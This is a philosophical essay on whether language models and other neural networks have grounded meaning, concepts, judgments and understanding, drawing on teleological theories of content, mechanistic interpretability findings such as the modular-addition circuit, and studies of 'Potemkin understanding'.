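In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning of their own, which he called the *symbol grounding problem*. He illustrated it with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no language could look up each word but would only find more words. Harnad thought that connecting symbols to sensory representations would give them this meaning.

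Coelho Mollo and Millière call the neural network version of the symbol grounding problem the *vector grounding problem*. They argue that Harnad's solution only links one representation to another, without explaining how the sensory representation is about anything. Linking words to other words or to a database has the same weakness. A solution has to explain *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and what it represents.

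On one proposal, a state must meet two conditions to be about a thing in the world. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps indirectly, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries that information. The second condition comes from *teleological* theories, which explain content by function. For example, a passing speck of dirt can activate a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap at it. That state helped the frog's ancestors survive by indicating flies, so it is wrong when a speck of dirt activates it.

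In a network, training takes the place of evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss. They see no reason this difference should matter, since both processes favour states because of their effects.

Training preserved an image classifier's dog state because it helped classify pictures that people had labelled "dog", so the state is in error when a fox activates it. This kind of selection narrows down what a state represents, but it doesn't always leave a single answer. The dog state's function might be to indicate dogs, pictures of dogs, or whatever would lead people to write "dog". The same uncertainty arises for animals. The philosopher Karen Neander thought the state that makes a toad snap at prey represents small, dark, moving things, while others think it represents food.

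Text-only models are trained to predict words, which makes it harder to show that their states are about the world. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this task concerns only relations between words, though he has since changed his view. But representing the world can help a model predict text, so Goldstein and Levinstein think this training could still select states for tracking the world. That is plausible where the texts are accurate, but training on texts that share a mistake rewards states for following the mistake.

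Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Suppose a model tends to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, because texts mention Sydney often. If people mark "Canberra" as correct, and do the same for the capitals of many other countries, training strengthens the states that carry information about which city is the capital. These states then persist because of how things are in the world. In a 2026 post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

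Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should make this difference, because most of what impresses people about language models comes from the earlier training. He calls fine-tuning relatively marginal. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a state's function depends on why the state persists, and a short period of training can change that. His premise is also less secure now, since Coelho Mollo and Millière report that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

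Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a better objection. Teleological theories became credible because they explained animals that lack language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, and he argues that the human raters, not the models, have the connection to the world. In the example above, if every rater had believed that Sydney was the capital, training would have made the model more likely to answer "Sydney".

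Schoolchildren also learn many facts from people who could be wrong. But a child's ideas of food and pain don't depend on anyone marking her answers, and a text-only model has no states that are independent in this way. Cojocariu's objection is therefore compatible with a model representing capitals through its raters, but it counts against comparing the model's whole situation with an animal's.

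### Meaning from a language community

Grindrod thinks that people have been asking the wrong question. In his view, the sentences a model writes can have meaning as sentences in a language, even if the model has no states with mental content. He distinguishes these sentences from accidental marks, such as an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned" but isn't about Nero.

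He develops this with two theories. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who also proposed the generality constraint. Evans held that each name belongs to a practice with *producers* and *consumers*. Aristotle's contemporaries were producers, because they could meet him and add information to the practice of using his name. People today are only consumers, but they still refer to Aristotle when they use his name. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

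The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains the meaning of words by the reasons people keep reproducing them. People keep making statements because statements usually help both speaker and hearer by giving the hearer a true belief. A particular statement has this function because it descends from earlier statements that had it, even if nobody has the corresponding thought on that occasion. Grindrod argues that a language model reproduces words because it has learned what led people to use them, so its words belong to the same line of descent.

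This fits how people use the outputs. When a model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, readers can check the sentence against the world without first settling whether the model believes anything. The theory is less successful at excluding simpler programs. Grindrod denies meaning to a program that chooses each word only by how often it followed the previous word. But those frequencies also depend on what people used the words for, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

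The argument also concerns sentences, not activations. An image classifier's printed label "dog" gets its meaning from English, whatever the state behind it represents. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to extend this inheritance of meaning to the internal states of language models. It says reference originates in human dealings with the world, and suggests that training on language turns some of the resulting patterns into stable vector structures that affect what the model does. If so, the model's reference is derivative, but it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting each state. Searle's two categories don't fit this case easily, because he was contrasting a person's thoughts with marks that do nothing by themselves.

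### Images, concepts and judgments

A theory of content has more to explain for some kinds of state than for others. An image can be of what it resembles or of what caused it, and these can differ. A composite portrait of six men is a picture of those six if its cause determines its object, but it may resemble a seventh man more than any of them. Neither cause nor resemblance makes it a picture of men in general. Similarly, neither makes the average activation for a class of dog pictures represent dogs in general. That activation comes from the dogs in the training set and lies near the activations for similar pictures, including some of foxes.

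A concept has to refer to a class that includes cases outside the system's training data. The training examples don't determine this class. If a system is trained on pictures of a thousand dogs, those animals are also mammals, pets and dogs photographed before the collection was finished. Pictures of cats labelled "cat" can rule out mammals and pets as the class, but no picture in the collection can show whether "dog" also covers dogs photographed later. People may get some help from their language community. Someone who can't tell a dog from a jackal in poor light can still mean dogs, because she uses the word as others do and would accept their correction. A text-only model has access to much of what people say about the boundaries of the class, but an image classifier doesn't.

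A judgment needs conditions under which it is true. For "this is a dog", those conditions involve a particular animal as well as the class of dogs. If a model receives a made-up sentence about a dog in a garden, there is no particular dog for the model to be right or wrong about. It is easier to say what would make "Paris is the capital of France" true, because both names already have referents, and the model can inherit those.

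The object of a proposition need not be a physical thing, as the Othello networks show. Some of them learned from randomly generated games that nobody had played on a board. Their state for "black disc on e4" can be right or wrong because the list of moves determines where the discs would be. A theory that required contact with a real board could not account for this, but selection explains it well, since information about the position helps the network predict legal moves.

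### Training on images, tools and actions

Many current models learn from pictures as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein think this gives the models a form of sensory grounding, because a picture of a cat and the word "cat" are represented in a shared space. They conclude that the argument against text-only models is fragile, since it doesn't apply to other models built in the same way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that pictures alone are enough to make a model's states about things in the world. A model can match photographs with captions by connecting patterns of pixels with patterns of words. To represent dogs, it still needs states that training selected for carrying information about dogs. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't supply such states either if the model only translates instructions into commands and another system moves the arm.

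Things are different when success in the world affects the training. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from combinations of pictures, language, the robot's bodily states and its movements. If training keeps a state because it helps the robot grasp cups, the state's function depends on where the cup is and not on anyone's description of it. This answers Cojocariu's objection for states about cups, but it does much less to answer it for states about dogs, unless being right about dogs also affects whether the robot succeeds.

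Training with tools can have a similar effect. In some training, a program runs the code that a model writes and rewards the model if the tests pass. People choose the tests, but the result depends on what the code does rather than on anyone's rating of it. Such training could select for states about files and programs. Giving a trained model a search engine would not, because the results would enter as more text and leave its weights unchanged.

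Tools also make it less clear which system has the content. An assistant may combine a language model with stored notes, a search engine and a program that repeatedly calls the model. If the notes record that a customer's dog is called Rex, the model may have no state about Rex until it reads them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories, and leave open whether the base model, a planning module or the whole arrangement has the content.

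They also suggest that a network's contents may not match human concepts at all. A state might respond to family dogs, friendly wolves in children's stories and soft toys, but not to guard dogs, because that grouping helps the network predict what people will write next. A researcher who tested the state only on photographs of pets would probably label it "dog".

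## Can a system understand without concepts or without judgments?

People use the word "understanding" for several different things, so a network might understand in one way and not in another. During an eclipse, for example, a person might understand the word "eclipse", know that an eclipse is happening, and see why it is happening (the moon has moved in front of the sun). Each of these can occur without the others. Someone can hear on the radio that an eclipse has begun without knowing what causes one, and an astronomer working in a cellar can know what causes eclipses without knowing that one has begun.

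### What each kind of understanding needs

Grasping what a term means requires a concept. A generic image of eclipses, for example, would not help someone make sense of "there was no eclipse last year". But someone can understand a term without judging that anything falls under it. People understand "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, and judge that there is none. Even if they must endorse some conditionals about phlogiston, as Frege holds on Brandom's reading, they can do that while only supposing that it exists.

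Knowing how things stand requires a judgment. A student who supposes, for an exercise, that the moon is covering the sun doesn't thereby know anything about the sky, even if she happens to be right. It is less clear that this kind of understanding requires concepts. A dog that saw its owner hide a ball behind the sofa knows, in the ordinary sense, where the ball is, and on Brentano's account it could be accepting just an image of the ball there. A thermostat has only a useful representation of the temperature, and is better described as *tracking* the temperature than knowing it, because nothing in the thermostat distinguishes how warm the room is from how warm it might be.

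Seeing why something holds takes both concepts and judgment. Explaining today's eclipse by the moon's position requires a general idea that would also apply to other moons and suns. The judgment is that one thing follows from another, and a person can make it without believing the claims involved. A historian who rejects the phlogiston theory, for example, can still see why chemists who believed it expected a candle to go out in a closed jar, since they thought the air would fill up with phlogiston.

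### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding based on what researchers find inside a model. They start from a widely shared idea in the theory of knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts fit together.

| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
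|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate feature |
| State of the world | Things that go together in fact | Weights linking features, or an internal record that the model updates | The bridge and San Francisco; the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A *circuit*, a group of components that carries out a reusable procedure | Addition on a clock face |

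These levels roughly match grasping a meaning, knowing what is true and seeing why. But a model could have the mechanism at each level without the understanding.

At the conceptual level, Beckmann and Queloz ask for more than a feature that responds to many appearances of cats. Once the feature is active, later parts of the model can activate "mammal" and "furry", which they compare to knowing that a bachelor is an unmarried man. This goes some way towards Brandom's requirement that a concept have consequences. But on their account the same kind of weights also stores ordinary facts, such as where a bridge is. Nothing in the mechanism shows which connections belong to the meaning of a word and which just happen to hold. (Some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line for people either.)

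At the next level, a strong weight from a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to a "San Francisco" feature would store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. A model could store Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street in the same way, so having such a weight does not amount to taking anything to be true. The Othello network is a better example because its record changes with every move. Its trainers withheld from training all games that began with one of the possible opening moves, about a quarter of the possible games, and the network still gave legal moves in them. Towards the end of a game it seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because shortcuts work well enough when few squares are empty. These results are good evidence that the network tracks the board, but the search for signs of belief showed that tracking is not enough for assent.

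The best example of the principled level is *modular addition*, in which numbers start again at zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Researchers trained a small transformer on sums with a limit of 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions over long lists of stored answers.

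The researchers found that the network had come to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. It gives each possible answer c a score on several circles, which turn at different speeds k:

score = cos(360° × k(a + b − c) / 113)

The right answer, 13, scores 1 on every circle, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. On the slowest circle, k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is nearly a tie. If we add a circle with k = 40, 14 scores −0.61 there, so its total is 0.39, against 2 for 13. But the wrong answer 16 still has a total of 1.91, so two circles aren't enough to separate the answers well, and the trained network combined five.

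Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, since it brings many facts under one true principle that extends to new cases. But an ordinary clock also adds by rotation. Moving the hour hand forward five hours from 9 brings it to 2, and nobody thinks the clock sees why 9 + 5 is 2 on a clock face. The network found its method through training, while a clockmaker designed the clock, but that is a difference in how they came to add this way. Someone who sees why the sums come out as they do can also explain them, or work out what changes if the limit is 114. The circuit does neither, and follows the principle without representing it as the reason for anything.

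Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that large models mix good mechanisms with bad ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate pathways that worked out the final digits. Researchers have also found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. People have a similar weakness, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice and overrule it, whereas language models seem to lack this kind of central control. So even when a model contains the right mechanism, that mechanism may not have produced a given answer.

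### Potemkin understanding

A model can also give a correct definition and then fail to use it. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it said the word did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this failure *Potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

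Mancoridis and colleagues begin their argument with exams. A few questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they write f* for the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere.

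For example, suppose people either know that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, think that the pattern is 5-8-5, or think that any three-line poem is a haiku. The question "Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku?" is then a keystone, because only people who know the rule answer no. But a model that accepts only 5-7-5 poems *about nature* might also answer no, even though it would wrongly reject haiku on other subjects. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, passing a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

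To find out whether this happens, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they then measured how often it failed to use them:

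| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28 per cent |
| Produce an example under set conditions | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

For the yes-or-no task, the researchers reported double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the results look worse. The objection is fair for that task, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not doubled.

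The same post makes a stronger objection, that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would combine right and wrong answers as the models did, but they did not give people the same test. They support the claim with selected mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. They also found that requiring correct answers to some yes-or-no questions, as well as a correct definition, only modestly improved the models' results on further questions. That is useful evidence about the models, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

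The results for separate subjects raise another doubt. For psychological biases, the yes-or-no questions were about posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three experts counted as the right answer. Claude 3.5 disagreed with the experts in about 31 per cent of cases. Yet the experts found no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of the same biases, though there were only about a dozen examples of each kind. It seems unlikely that a model could do this without some grasp of the biases, so many of the posts may have been hard to classify. In game theory, two models failed every time they had to produce an example. But one of those tasks was to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs that gave an exact number of outcomes of a certain type, and a person who understood the concept could easily get that wrong too.

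The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on experts or definitions. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked them separately whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in 1 or 2 per cent. A consistent but unusual idea of a haiku therefore can't fully explain GPT-4o's mistakes. The test is less informative about o3-mini, because a model could apply a wrong idea of a haiku consistently.

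*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they claim to, recommends measuring the parts of an ability separately. A Korean benchmark, *KLEAR* (2026), does this by distinguishing missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. Its questions require the same knowledge but increasingly demanding applications of it. For three Korean models, failures of application rose from 37 per cent of errors at the easiest level to 77 per cent at the hardest. Giving models the knowledge they needed fixed most errors at the middle level, but at the hardest level accuracy still ranged from 63 to 94 per cent. These results show a gap between having information and using it, independently of the Potemkin study.

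But the size of the gap varies. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what people in a story know or believe with how well they use this to predict and assess those people's actions. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4 per cent on recognising and 27.5 per cent on applying. On another, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying. The researchers also recovered some of the lost accuracy by intervening. In Harding's terms, the model already carried the information but did not always use it.

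### Can mathematics be done without concepts?

The strongest models now solve research-level problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only recite definitions. To prove something new, one has to apply definitions many times, without a mistake, to cases that no text has discussed. If a model misapplied definitions 28 per cent of the time, it would correctly complete a proof that applied them 20 times only about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.72²⁰).

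Models can succeed more often than this without being more reliable at each step, because they can make many attempts and discard the bad ones. Some use a mechanical proof checker to do this. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a test of a capability fails if a system without the relevant mechanism can pass it. Blind search with a proof checker could pass an easy test. But with ten possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ routes to try, so something has to pick out the promising ones. Narrowing the choice to two moves per step leaves about a million routes, which a computer can search. Good hunches might narrow the choice this much for a familiar type of problem.

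Hunches tied to familiar problems are much less likely to work across many branches of mathematics. To choose well there, a system needs states that apply to new cases and combine with one another, which are the two marks of a concept. So if a model can do original mathematics on many subjects, the best explanation is that it has mathematical concepts, at least in this functional sense. A correct final number alone would be weaker evidence, as is a correct grid in an ARC puzzle.

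This doesn't apply to other subjects. A definition settles which numbers are prime, and everything else about primes can be inferred from it. Dogs have no such definition, so a model could have an excellent concept of primes and a poor one of dogs.

Mathematics is also weaker evidence of judgment than of concepts. A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption the prover rejects, such as that the square root of 2 is a fraction, and she has to keep it apart from what she has established. A proof-checking program also keeps the two apart, by recording which lines depend on which assumptions, but there is no reason to say that it believes the theorem.

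### Understanding as ability and as conscious grasp

One response is that deciding whether a model understands does not require finding concepts inside it. Wittgenstein noted that the word "understands" is closely related to "can". On this view, to understand eclipses is to be able to predict them, explain them, answer questions about unusual cases and correct mistakes, whatever inner states make this possible. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) similarly argues that critics who demand "deep structure" or "grounded meaning" are relying on their own theories of language, and that what matters is mastery of how words relate in use.

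The ability view fits how people assess each other, since teachers judge students' understanding by what they can do. The usual objection is that a list of answers could have the same abilities. A complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries (113²) and would answer as well as the network that rotates numbers. A defender can reply that the table can't explain a sum or adapt to modulo 114, but the network can't either, so if understanding is ability, both understand addition equally little.

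The objection loses its force when abilities are open-ended. Nobody could list answers to every question about eclipses, so a system that can answer new ones must build its answers from reusable parts. On the ability view, inner format therefore still matters as evidence of what a system can do. If researchers find that a model relies on a caption or a rule of thumb, they have reason to expect its ability to fail in unusual cases. Performance can also be evidence about inner format. Williams and colleagues point out that success on a task does not reveal how a model does it, but careful tests of where the model fails can help identify the mechanism.

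The opposing view is that abilities are never enough, because to understand something is to grasp it consciously. Searle's Chinese room argument appeals to this intuition. The experience of following every step of a proof by rote and then suddenly seeing how it works also seems to support it. But people who have this experience can usually also do something new, such as adapt the proof, so it doesn't show that the feeling is what they had been missing. The feeling can also mislead, as when a solution that seems perfectly clear in a dream turns out to be nonsense in the morning.

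Someone who has never seen colours is a better case for the view. She could learn from books and instruments to reason about red without error, yet she would still seem to be missing part of what others mean by it. This makes it plausible that grasping some terms requires experience. That is much less plausible for "prime number" or "debt", where nothing seems to be missing once a person can use the idea in every way that others do. Someone who insists that an unconscious system understands nothing even in these cases has made consciousness part of the definition of understanding, so no test of what a system can do would settle whether it understands.

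### From images to no understanding, and from concepts to a mind

The argument that a network understands nothing because it has only blended images assumes that all understanding requires concepts. Grasping what "debt" or "not" means does require them, but the dog that knows where its ball is may understand something without them. Images can also help people see why something is true, as when someone turns a sofa around in her mind and sees why it won't fit through the door. She uses the image together with general ideas, as Berkeley's geometer does with his triangle, so it matters what else a system has and how it uses its images.

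The argument also depends on the word "only". Researchers would have to show that no other part of the network gives its images a general use, and failing to find a concept with one method, such as a linear probe, does not show this. The argument is strongest for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, where the rest of the system only prints the label. Even then, it leaves open whether the classifier tracks how things are.

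The inference from having concepts to having a mind needs even more support. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes having a mind to mean having beliefs, desires and intentions. It finds strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but argues that a mind also requires stable dispositions to act. Suppose a model prefers a safe investment to a risky one when the safe one is listed first, and the risky one when the order is reversed. Each answer might draw on good concepts of risk and money, but no single desire would explain both. The paper finds that the way models play games suggests richer plans of action, but concludes that the evidence is not decisive.

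Having a concept is not enough for belief, which also requires assent. A belief also needs a subject, and how stable a language model's goals are may depend on whether that subject is the weights, a single conversation or a larger system. If having a mind also requires consciousness, then a system with concepts, beliefs and stable goals could not be said to have a mind without a further argument that anything with them must also have experiences.
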